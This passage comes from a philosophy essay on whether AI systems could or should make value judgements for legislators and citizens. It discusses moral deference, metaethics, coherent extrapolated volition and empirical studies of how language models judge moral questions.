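One of Coglianese and Lehr's imagined systems shows how this would work. It monitors oil and gas pipelines and automatically shuts down any section that seems likely to fail. Call the probability of failure p, the cost of a false alarm C1 and the cost of a missed failure C2. Shutting the section down is a mistake if nothing was wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Leaving it running is a mistake if it fails, so the expected cost of that is p × C2. Shutting it down is the better choice when p × C2 is larger than (1 − p) × C1, which simplifies to:

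p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a missed failure is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the section should be shut down when the chance of failure exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If a missed failure is only 5 times worse, the threshold is 1/6, or about 16.7 per cent. If the system reports a 10 per cent chance of failure, an official who thinks a miss is 20 times worse should shut the section down, while one who thinks it is 5 times worse should leave it running, even though they agree about every fact.

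Jeffrey's reply works well here. The machine supplies p, officials choose the ratio once, and the system can apply it to thousands of sections of pipeline. The danger is that a programmer sets the threshold without anyone noticing that this involves a value judgement. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* describes how a bank might design a credit system mainly to avoid risky borrowers, even if it also turned away people who would have repaid. The bank may be happy with that balance of errors, but those applicants had no part in choosing it.

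Philosophers still disagree about whether Jeffrey's reply succeeds. Rudner had anticipated it, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10 per cent. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, in part by generalising his assumption about how they report their results. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk*, Henschen thinks that Rudner's defenders have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Isaac Levi, who objected that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act and that only the second requires values.

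For a single, well-defined event such as a pipeline failure, Jeffrey seems to be right about nearly everything that matters. Somebody has to decide whether a small leak counts as a failure and how much testing the system needs, but officials can make those decisions too, and these choices will usually matter less than choosing between 4.8 and 16.7 per cent. The reply is weaker for a law with hundreds of effects. A readable report has to leave most of them out, and choosing which to omit means judging which are important. Better technology would not entirely remove this problem, because even an ideal AI would be reporting to people with limited time.

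### Finding out what one wants

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials cannot first rank their values and then look for the policy that serves those values best, because people mostly do not know how they rank their values in general. They find out by comparing particular policies, so they choose their values and their policy together. The philosopher Henry Richardson argued in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that thinking about means can rightly lead people to revise their ends. If so, deliberation about aims has to continue while officials work out the policy.

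Suppose a voter tells the machine that preventing a death is worth 6 million euros. The machine applies her figure everywhere and recommends closing a rural ambulance station that costs 7 million euros for each death it prevents. When she sees this, she realises she also wants nobody to live an hour from help, something she had never had reason to consider. Lindblom and Richardson would probably say that she had learnt something about her own values, though one could also say she was being inconsistent. If they are right, her aims were incomplete when the machine started work.

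Part of this difficulty is lack of information. Brennan points out that voters choosing between environmental protection and economic growth need to know how much of one they would have to give up for the other, which takes a lot of social science to find out. An AI could show them forecasts before they choose. But people sometimes change their minds only after living with a result, and no forecast can fully replace that experience. Christiano allows for this, since he expects citizens to rethink their aims once they see what a society that has pursued them is like. An ideal AI might predict that the voter would change her mind about the ambulance station, but if it acted on that prediction without asking her, it would be deciding what she was going to value.

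Brennan also doubts that citizens are competent to choose aims. He says that bias and party loyalty distort people's thinking about values as much as about facts, and that many students cannot grasp the basic issues of political philosophy even when their grades depend on it. But failing a philosophy course is weak evidence that someone cannot judge how much delay a safer road is worth. If Brennan is right, his argument is also a reason to let somebody else choose the aims, which goes well beyond the proposal here.

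### Asking people again

If people cannot fully set their aims in advance, they might keep revising them. Hofweber and colleagues propose a system for regulation that could allow this. Each group with a stake in a rule would have its own AI model, which would learn the group's preferences partly from what members enter on a website or in an app. The system would then combine the preferences into a recommendation, within the limits of the law. If the facts or people's values changed, it could recalculate cheaply and alert the regulator that an old rule might no longer be justified. The regulator would still decide, and might have to publish reasons for rejecting the recommendation. Hofweber and colleagues say nobody has yet built such a system for regulation. They prefer many models to one large one because a single model's stated reasons for an answer may not be what produced it.

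The method of combining preferences makes a large difference. One example is a decision about where to put several polluting power plants. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are five neighbourhoods of equal size. If one gets all the plants, it suffers 50 units of harm and the others suffer none. If the plants are spread out, each suffers 8. In a majority vote, four neighbourhoods choose to put all the plants in the fifth. If votes are weighted by what each neighbourhood stands to lose, the fifth has 42 units at stake and the other four have 32 between them, so the plants are spread out.

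Hofweber and colleagues say that weighting votes this way favours fairness, but it doesn't always protect the unlucky neighbourhood. If spreading the plants caused 12 units of harm in each neighbourhood, the fifth would have 38 units at stake against a combined 48 for the other four, and it would get all the plants after all. A rule that always protected the worst-off neighbourhood would spread the plants in both cases.

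Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a method means choosing between values. The groups' models could not choose the method by voting, because they would first need a method for counting that vote. Somebody outside the system has to choose it and decide which groups get a model.

Repeated consultation partly answers Lindblom. A voter who changes her mind about ambulance stations would not have to wait years for officials to reopen the question. But the proposed system starts from people's preferences, and Lindblom argued that people form many of these by seeing what must be given up for a policy. The system would therefore have to show each group what its stated preferences led to, including the effects on other people, and then ask again. Designers could add this step, but it would work less well for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as building a power plant that may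 stand for forty years.

Asking citizens again also changes the original proposal, because they would be judging the means instead of leaving them to the machine. They could not do this for thousands of rules a year. Between consultations, the system would face trade-offs that nobody had considered, and it would have to put each one to the public or infer an answer from what people had said about other cases. Always asking would save people little work. If the system acted on its own inference, even with a separate AI proxy predicting each citizen's choice, people would have delegated a value judgement to it and would have reason to care how good its judgement was.

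## Whether an AI could know better about values, and whether to take its word

Suppose a parliament is debating a ban on keeping hens in cages. Its members agree on how the ban would affect egg prices and how hens behave in and out of cages, but they disagree on whether to pass it. They ask an AI system, which answers that they should. Whether the system could know this better than they do depends on what would make its answer right. Some theories in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with this question, make it much more plausible than others that a machine could know better.

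According to moral realism, some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If it is wrong to cage hens, it would still be wrong if everybody approved, and an AI might discover that it is wrong, much as it might discover a mathematical proof. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could do ethics better than people "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". His claim covers only questions with correct answers that reasoning and evidence can settle.

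Realists have to explain what would count as evidence for a moral claim, since no instrument detects wrongness. Philosophers usually test a moral principle against human reactions to its consequences. A system that learned from human writing would start with the same reactions, including the mistaken ones. If it had read only books from 1750, it would have found plenty of support for slavery. It might also have found that slaveholders' arguments contradicted their other beliefs, and an AI could be much better than people at finding such contradictions. But moral beliefs can be consistent and still be wrong. Realism therefore allows that a machine could know better than people, but doesn't make it likely that any particular machine does.

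Subjectivists think moral judgements are about the speaker's own attitudes, so "caging hens is wrong" is true if the speaker disapproves of caging hens. Relativists usually say the truth depends on a society's standards instead. An AI could still be useful on either view, because people are often unsure what they approve of, and a system that had read everything a voter ever wrote might describe her attitudes better than she could. But it would only be reporting attitudes, and somebody would have to decide whose. If most people in cities disapprove of cages and most farmers do not, the system cannot work out from research which group's attitudes to report, and choosing the majority would itself be a value judgement.

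Relativism also limits how far an AI could improve on the values of the society around it. If a country's deepest standards endorsed slavery, an accurate system would report that slavery was permissible there. Many philosophers consider this a good reason to reject relativism. Someone who accepts relativism anyway cannot hope for an AI that corrects a society's basic values.

Expressivists deny that moral judgements describe anything. They think someone who calls cages wrong is expressing disapproval, a little like booing. If so, a system without attitudes could produce the sentence without making the judgement. If disapproving of cruelty just means steadily avoiding it, criticising it and planning against it, some AI systems may already come close to disapproving. If it also requires feeling something, nobody knows whether any AI system disapproves of anything. Expressivists such as Simon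 Blackburn still think that attitudes can improve, for example by becoming better informed or more sympathetic. A voter who agrees could consistently say that a machine's attitudes were better than her own, although she would be judging them by her existing standards.

### Answers that a procedure makes right

Constructivists think that the right answer is whatever a fair procedure among the people concerned would produce, or has produced. The implications for machines depend on the kind of procedure. John Rawls distinguished several kinds in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure, because a court that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person. A fair lottery is a pure procedure, because there is no correct winner before the draw and whoever wins is entitled to the prize.

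A machine that identified guilty people more reliably than juries do would be doing what a trial is meant to do, but a machine that predicted a lottery's result could not replace the lottery. Rawls pointed out that a pure procedure makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out. If a man knows that he would have won 100 euros from a friend had they bet on last night's match, he still has no right to take the money from her, because they made no bet.

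If lawmaking resembles a trial, a sufficiently reliable AI could replace the legislature without making the laws less just. If it resembles a lottery, an AI could predict what a fair parliament would decide, but its prediction wouldn't make the law just. Rawls thought that lawmaking was partly like each. Justice rules out some laws, and a legislature can pass one by mistake. But on many questions of economic and social policy, justice allows a range of laws, and the just one is whichever the legislature has properly enacted. For example, justice might rule out taxing only the poor but allow a top rate of either 40 or 45 per cent. An AI could warn a parliament that a proposed law was outside the range, but it couldn't discover the just rate within the range, because there wouldn't be one until parliament had enacted it.

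Constructivism doesn't always require people to take part, however. Rawls worked out the principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they did not know whether they were rich or poor, talented or not. He thought everyone in that position would reason the same way, so one philosopher could work out the result alone, and presumably a machine could too. Jürgen Habermas, by contrast, requires real discussion among the people affected. Only a theory like his gives people a role that a machine's reasoning cannot replace, though it has trouble with the hens, who are affected by the law but cannot join the discussion.

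### Choices with no best option

There may also be choices where an AI could know everything relevant and still not find a best option. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to such choices. He first rejects two simpler ways of deciding what to delegate. He argues that the stakes can't settle the question, because people already trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks such as trading stocks and driving cars. He also argues that it doesn't matter whether a decision is personal, because if there were a correct answer about which job suited someone best, it would be absurd for her to ignore it.

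He then imagines someone choosing between a career as an accountant, which offers more financial security, and one as a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure. She considers both carefully and concludes that neither is better. They need not be equally good, however. If they were, adding $500 a year to the accountant's pay would make accounting the better career, and she may well think that it wouldn't. Chang therefore calls the careers "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. In such a case, the chooser has to commit herself to being one sort of person or the other, and her commitment gives her a reason that she did not have before. Kozlovski accepts that an algorithm could easily pick a career for her, but he objects that she would be giving up the power to shape who she is.

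The argument from the $500 may show only that she is unsure. Someone who lifts two suitcases and cannot tell which is heavier still could not tell if a coin were added to one, yet the suitcases have definite weights. If values are like weights, an ideal AI could tell her which career is better. Chang and Kozlovski think values are not like weights, because no single scale measures both security and artistic pleasure. It is hard to see how an experiment could settle this. But people have this difficulty in such a wide range of cases that ignorance alone seems an incomplete explanation.

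Kozlovski extends the idea to societies, which have to choose, for example, between spending on the people who are worst off and on those who would benefit most. The argument is weaker here because the accountant commits only herself, whereas a majority in parliament also commits the people who voted against it. The minority does not choose its own commitments, whether other people or a machine chooses for it. But if some choices really are hard in Chang's sense, a perfectly accurate AI would report that neither option is better, so knowing better about values would include recognising which decisions to hand back to people.

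### Google Morals

Even if an AI does know better, people might have reasons not to take its word. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) says he depends on Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers any moral question. A user who wonders whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of an animal types in the question and believes the answer. Howell thinks something is wrong with this, even if there are objective moral truths and the user knows the app is reliable.

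The philosopher Sarah McGrath examined this discomfort in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Deference is "pure" when a person adopts someone's moral view without relying on them for any non-moral facts. A person who stops eating meat because a biologist tells her that cows feel pain is deferring about biology. If she already knows all about cows and stops because a friend tells her that eating them is wrong, she is deferring purely about morality. Many people would find this strange, which is a problem particularly for moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts. If some people know more of these facts than others, asking them should be as sensible as asking for directions.

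People who refuse to defer on moral questions think it important to make up their own minds. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, points out that if they believed there were no moral facts, they ought to give up making moral judgements altogether, so that belief seems a poor explanation of their refusal. Howell uses a case of amnesia to argue against another possible explanation, that people cannot tell who the moral experts are. If he forgot his wife's name and found it in his old diary, he should believe the diary. If he forgot his values and read there that he used to think abortion wrong, it would seem odd to adopt that belief on that basis, although he has no more reason to suspect his former self of lying or incompetence about abortion than about the name.

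*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the suspicion of moral deference to a more general problem with deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself, on any subject. Most people are each other's peers about morality, so they should not simply adopt one another's views. This would favour machines if it is the whole explanation, because the suspicion ought to disappear when the adviser is clearly superior, as Google Morals is by stipulation. Howell's feeling that something is still wrong with using the app counts against this being the whole explanation, but only to the extent that readers share it.

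Howell also finds some kinds of deference worse than others. He sees little wrong with deferring about facts that bear on a moral question. He finds it somewhat troubling if a woman whose parents ask whether they were good parents turns to a priest to reconcile honesty with honouring them. The priest acts as a kind of moral calculator, weighing values she already holds, and Howell is more troubled if she does not know which of those values the priest used. He is most troubled by a person who asks which values to have. An AI system that applied a constitution's stated principles to a bill would be close to the calculator, while one that told a nation to stop caring about equality would be telling it which values to have. Citizens might not be able to tell whether a system was applying existing principles or supplying new values.

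### What the person who defers misses

Hills has developed the best-known explanation of what is lost by deferring, starting with *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She argues that someone who defers can gain moral knowledge but misses moral understanding, which consists of being able to explain in one's own words why something is wrong, follow someone else's explanation, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. A man who believes that cages are wrong only because an app told him so may not know what to think about crowded barns. Hills compares understanding to a skill. Like riding a bicycle, it takes practice, and people usually cannot acquire it just by being told things.

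Hills also thinks understanding makes actions more admirable. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because honesty is good for business. His action is right but earns him no moral credit. Hills says something similar of a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right, since he is not responding to the reasons that make it right. Howell disagrees. A woman might learn from her priest that lying is wrong and afterwards tell the truth because lying is wrong, rather than because the priest said so. How she learned it need not be her reason for acting.

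Howell instead thinks the problem is one of character. He describes a man called Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google whether causing needless pain is bad, and can then explain the answer's implications at length. Howell contrasts him with Ursula, who has no theories and explains herself badly, but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel does better on Hills's account, because he has most of the abilities she lists, but most readers would probably rather have Ursula as a neighbour. Howell explains this by arguing that Urkel's beliefs do not come from compassion or any other virtue, and that an app can supply a belief without the feelings or motivation that normally go with it. Hills replies that trusting someone reliable might be a first step towards virtue, with the feelings coming later.

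McGrath defends a view closer to Hills's in a more recent talk, *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, arguing that pure deference leaves people unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She is answering Paulina Sliwa and Williamson, who think there is less to explain. Sliwa attributes the oddness of pure deference to badly chosen examples. In her view, anyone who has to ask whether it is wrong to kill innocent people already has something wrong with him, and it is surely good that he asks. Williamson, writing in 2025, treats the unease as a parochial preference for autonomy that other cultures might not share.

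None of these arguments shows that people should ignore an app that they know to be right. Hills allows that children and some adults should defer. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it, and who should probably believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that moral understanding is valuable but points out that this makes relying on someone's word less than ideal, not bad. The user could also accept the app's answer tonight and keep thinking about it tomorrow. If the app gave its reasons and he came to understand why they supported its answer, he would have taken advice, which Hills does not object to.

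### When the mistakes fall on other people

Someone who decides for herself whether to eat a steak gains the understanding, although the cow bears some of the risk that she is wrong. A legislator's mistakes fall almost entirely on other people, which makes the philosopher David Enoch's argument in *Moral Deference* especially relevant to lawmaking. Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when all else is equal, so deferring to a moral expert who is less likely to be wrong can be admirable and is sometimes morally required.

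Suppose a legislator gets 70 of every 100 moral questions right, and she knows that an AI system gets 90 right. If she works out each answer herself, she will make 20 more mistakes per 100 than if she relied on the system. She may become wiser by doing so, but a prisoner who serves five years under one of her unjust laws is unlikely to think that was worth it. Howell observes that a surgeon who arrives with a textbook is not much of a surgeon, even if he follows it flawlessly. But the patient would still choose him over a surgeon who knew everything by heart and made more mistakes.

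Many legislators already vote as their party tells them on bills they have not read. If they should not follow an AI because they ought to understand what they vote for, they should not follow a party whip without that understanding either. Someone who objects only to following the AI needs another reason, such as that voters chose the party.

Enoch's argument becomes more complicated when a whole parliament adopts it. Imagine 101 legislators who are each right 70 per cent of the time and whose mistakes are independent of one another. By the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, a majority of them will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If they all defer to an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, each member becomes more accurate but the parliament becomes less accurate, because everyone repeats the AI's mistakes. Real legislators share parties, newspapers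 and prejudices, so their mistakes are far from independent and a real majority is much less reliable than the theorem suggests, but the AI should still be compared with the parliament as a whole rather than with one member.

Part of the case for understanding does apply to legislators, because their understanding partly benefits other people. They have to amend bills when circumstances change, which requires drawing conclusions about new cases. They also make demands on people who disagree with them and can reasonably ask why. Howell writes that a person who cannot explain a moral belief is less fit to judge others or, as a citizen, to take part in governing them. An ideal AI could amend the bills and publish excellent explanations. That would largely meet citizens' need for reasons, but legislators would have little to do except pass on the AI's explanations.

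Enoch thinks deference seems fishy because moral judgements often go with emotions about particular things, such as a hen's suffering, whereas a person who defers may care only about doing whatever is right, without knowing what that is. Voters may likewise want a representative who cares about them in particular, which seems reasonable. But given a choice between a caring legislator who made many serious mistakes and an indifferent one who made few, most of the people affected by the mistakes would have good reason to choose the indifferent one. So the argument for understanding is strongest when people are deciding how to live their own lives, and weaker as a reason for humans to keep making the laws.

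Enoch's argument depends on there being a wrong answer to avoid. If two laws are on a par, or if only a real vote can make one of them just, deferring to a machine does not reduce any risk.

### Deferring to a superintelligence

Bostrom takes the case for deference furthest. The "principle of epistemic deference", which the EA Forum's entry on it traces to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than people's, so people should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. Deferring would not yet give the superintelligence any power, and whether knowing better gives anyone a right to rule is a separate question. But people who accepted the principle would find it hard to explain why they kept voting for laws they believed to be wrong.

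The feasibility of deferring to an AI system depends partly on whether people can recognise that it deserves deference. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) suggests that some AI systems qualify as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" because of their demonstrated reliability. Reliability is much harder to demonstrate about values than about X-rays. *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it* (Tsai and Ku, 2024) warns that people might lose phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, if they stopped using it. It recommends a compromise called "epistemic heed", which means reasoning for oneself as far as possible while heeding what a superintelligence says. This would preserve more understanding than simple deference, but it gives less guidance when a person has reasoned carefully, listened carefully and still disagrees.

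In the same book, Bostrom considers giving a superintelligence the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leaving it to find out what that is. This would be a sensible goal if moral realism were true. If not, the machine would be looking for something that does not exist, and Bostrom suggests it could then fall back on coherent extrapolated volition.

That plan comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A does what he asked but does not really help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known more. Yudkowsky calls this better-informed wish Fred's volition. He proposes that a superintelligence should work out the volition of humanity as a whole by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were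 more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

The machine would act only where these predicted wishes agreed strongly enough. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who shared it, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. In his first version of the plan, Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. When the predictions became too chaotic, the machine would suspend itself or call a programmer rather than guess.

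Yudkowsky did not intend the result to be a permanent government. The process would find out what humanity wanted next, which might be a constitution, a legislative procedure or no AI at all. If people would not want a machine to predict their wishes, the machine should detect this and stop.

This is perhaps the strongest argument for delegating value judgements, because it does not depend on realism. The process should find any moral argument so good that everyone would accept it after enough thought, and if there is none, it still works from what people care about. It also allows for moral progress. Yudkowsky asks whether people today might look like barbarians to their descendants, as slaveholders do to people now. A system that only applied current opinion would preserve its mistakes. He also does not think programmers have any special right to set humanity's values, which is one of his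 reasons for consulting everyone.

### Who decides how to idealise people

The machine would need instructions for turning actual people into wiser ones, and different instructions could produce different wishes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief of his tribe with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract problem about patterns on a grid. The scientist knows more, but it would be strange to say that the hunter-gatherer had wanted to solve her problem all along. Education changes what people want as well as showing them how to get it.

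The order of experiences could also matter. Suppose a voter has no settled view on assisted dying. In one simulation, she spends ten years nursing people in pain who beg to die, and she comes to favour it. In another, she spends ten years with disabled people whose relatives press them to die, and she comes to oppose it. Both versions know more than she did at the start. The machine could then give each version the other's experience, but the first ten years may have changed what each notices and whom she trusts. The instruction to make her "more the person she wishes she were" is no easier to follow. A devout man may wish that he never doubted, but granting this would remove one of his ways of finding out that he was wrong.

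Yudkowsky concedes that programmers would have to choose a starting point and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He answers that the process could revise its own instructions. It would ask the idealised people how they ought to have been idealised, which might correct a poor first choice. This works if every reasonable starting point leads to the same result. He admits that different starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standards, and says he would then accept any that turned out to be good to live in. People who ended up with the result they liked less could reasonably ask why the programmers' starting point had settled it.

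Somebody also has to decide whose wishes to count. Yudkowsky would start with the people who exist today and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. The hens, likewise, would matter only as far as idealised humans cared about them. He prefers to start with humanity's collective wishes because he thinks a society could later let each person's wishes govern that person's own life, but could not go back from that to collective wishes. His reason may be good, but the choice is a value judgement made before the machine has predicted anything.

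People cannot delegate every value judgement, even to an ideal AI, because they have to make at least one in order to delegate the rest. If realism is true and one way of idealising people is objectively best, the AI could find it, but someone would first have to decide to make the AI look for it. If no way is objectively best, the AI has nothing to find. Whoever writes a constitution also has to choose a procedure before anyone can use it, and few people conclude from this alone that constitutions are illegitimate.

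Yudkowsky was less sure whether anyone should check the result before it took effect. He thought that in ordinary life, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know what that person really wants. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But he pointed out that an American from 1800, shown the country in 2000, might have been horrified by interracial marriage and rejected that future entirely. A judge who uses today's values might likewise block the moral progress that the process was meant to allow. Without a judge, though, nobody could stop the process if the machine had made mistakes in working out people's idealised values.

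## What tests of AI judgement show

Before letting a machine decide what matters more, people would want evidence that it decides well. The political scientist Robert Dahl explained why such evidence is hard to get, though he was writing about human rulers. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had in effect left nuclear strategy to a small group of specialists. These specialists knew far more than voters about missiles, but their training made them no better than anyone else at deciding whether to threaten cities or how much risk of war to accept to deter an enemy.

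In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl discussed Plato's idea that a class of wise guardians should rule. Guardians would need technical competence, to know what their policies would do, and moral competence, to know which results were worth having. Examiners can test technical competence, but nobody has a test of moral competence that everyone affected would accept, and whoever set one would need someone else to certify their own moral competence. Christiano leaves the choice of aims to all citizens for much the same reason.

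Elected legislators have not passed such an examination either, but they don't have to claim to be wiser than the voters, and the voters can remove them. Certification matters most when the case for giving someone power rests on their superior judgement, as the case for an AI legislator usually does.

### Prewitt's argument

Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, an essay for the RadicalxChange foundation, applies a similar thought to AI and adds a prediction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

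1. People's value judgements are fallible, so an AI could be better at them without being perfect.
2. To find out whether it is better, people need a standard. They can devise a metric, ask an authority or poll the public, but each of these already assumes some view of what is good.
3. Developers can still train an AI to predict how people will answer moral questions, and tests of its moral ability will reward this.
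4. Thinking about values takes effort, so the better the predictions become, the more people will adopt the AI's answers as their own.
5. People's answers then drift towards the AI's, and its scores rise even if the technology has not improved.

An invented example shows how the drift would work. Suppose an AI system gives the same answers as the public 70 per cent of the time. Half of the public then start copying it, while the other half answer as before. The system now agrees with the copiers every time and with the rest 70 per cent of the time, so its overall score rises to 85 per cent, even though the system itself has not changed.

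Chess players who learn from machines can check by the rules of the game that the machine wins. Prewitt thinks people who learned their values from an AI would have no such check, so they could not tell whether they were improving, like the chess players, or getting worse, like the followers of a demagogue. He expects measured moral ability either to rise sharply or to level off at roughly human level, depending on whether people defer to AI.

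His claim that every standard assumes a view of value is clearest when the standard is an expert's judgement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for giving doctors ethical advice. A medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. She scored how strongly four duties, including respect for the patient's autonomy, applied to each possible response, and said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that would explain all her choices. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, and medical ethicists do disagree, so a perfect score would show only that it had learned to predict one ethicist's choices.

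There is some evidence that people could drift in the way Prewitt fears. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that AI-generated advice changed people's moral decisions as much as human advice did, whether it recommended altruism or selfishness. When an AI and a human gave conflicting advice, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed. But changing a person's answer in an experiment is a much smaller effect than changing a whole culture, and since people judged the advice by its content, they were not simply obeying the AI.

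Researchers could also detect the drift by keeping an old copy of a system and scoring it against public opinion every year. Since the copy would not change, a rise in its score would mean that public opinion had moved towards the copy's answers. It would not show whether opinion had changed for the better, since people also change their minds when they hear a good argument. So Prewitt seems right that a rising score could not show that the AI's judgement is good.

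He goes further and says that efforts to measure it will "never tell us anything worth taking seriously". This is too strong, because a test can show that a judge is unreliable even if it can't show that one is reliable. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees and then 35 in the same bath a second later, we know it is broken without knowing how warm the water is. Similar tests exist for moral judgement, but most of the experiments that have made the news are of a different kind.

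### Advice that people approve of

The best known of these experiments compared GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Danica Dillion and colleagues, who published the study in 2025, asked 900 people, recruited online, to rate the advice on 50 dilemmas. According to Scientific American, the raters found GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the two did not differ significantly in nuance. In a companion study, raters preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people, though by small margins.

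The study measures how much readers approved of the advice. Even their ratings of how "correct" it was are opinions, and nobody followed up with the people who had the dilemmas to see how things turned out. Being rated above a respected columnist is still an achievement, and it suggests that many people would be willing to take a machine's advice.

Approval of moral advice may depend largely on how it is written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing which came from people and which from GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure. University students wrote the human answers, and their prose was probably less polished. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style. Researchers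 could test this by having an editor rewrite both sets of answers in the same plain style before anyone rates them.

Expert raters may be harder to impress with good prose. Salinas and colleagues (2026) compared answers by law professors and language models, in a field where many questions have no single correct answer. The evaluators preferred the models' answers and flagged 3.53 per cent of them as harmful, compared with 12.06 per cent of the professors'. Their preferences were consistent with one another and reflected shared professional standards. These results measure expert approval and have the same limits as the grading in GDPval.

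### Agreement with people

Other researchers ask whether models make the same moral judgements as people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a team led by Matthew Grizzard had two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predict how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The team then compared the predictions with the average ratings of 940 people. The predictions correlated closely with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Both findings can be true because correlation only shows that two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not that they match. The models rated good actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse.

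*Position* (2026), a paper on moral benchmarks, argues that most existing tests check whether a model reproduces people's broad values and priorities, but seldom check whether it can apply moral principles correctly to particular cases. Nearly everyone values honesty and kindness, for example, but valuing both does not settle how much a doctor should tell a frightened patient who has asked not to hear the prognosis.

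Agreement with the public is the right measure if the system's job is to report what people think. It is a poor measure of good judgement, because a model wiser than the public would score lower whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

### Checks that do not need the right answer

Some tests avoid this problem by comparing a model's answers with one another. One such test checks for consistency. If a system ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above fairness, it should also rank honesty above fairness, whatever the true order is. Logicians call this property transitivity. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses it to test moral competence, based on the probabilities that models assign to their possible answers.

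Even this test is not quite neutral. For the person described earlier, careers in music and accountancy are on a par but not equal. If a tester forces her to choose, she might reasonably pick accountancy over music on Monday, and on Tuesday pick music over accountancy plus $500. She also prefers accountancy plus $500 to accountancy alone. Her three choices form a circle, so a strict tester would mark her down, but if Chang is right about such cases, she made no mistake. A fair test would have to allow the answer that neither option is better.

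AI systems also have difficulty with consistency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), drawing on a research plan by Haas and colleagues, says that a language model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of its own. Two legislators who phrase their questions differently might then get advice from incompatible perspectives. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests for structural conditions of this kind, without comparing models to people, and argues that agents built on language models lack what they need for coherent alignment.

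Researchers also test whether models ignore morally irrelevant details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", a difference that no moral theory treats as relevant. They conclude that earlier claims about which moral preferences models hold are untenable, because the presentation of the options had distorted the results.

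For the first study in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between private and group interests to 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the dilemmas, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, confirmed this and found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague's fraud and when asked whether to keep quiet about it. Both tendencies appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

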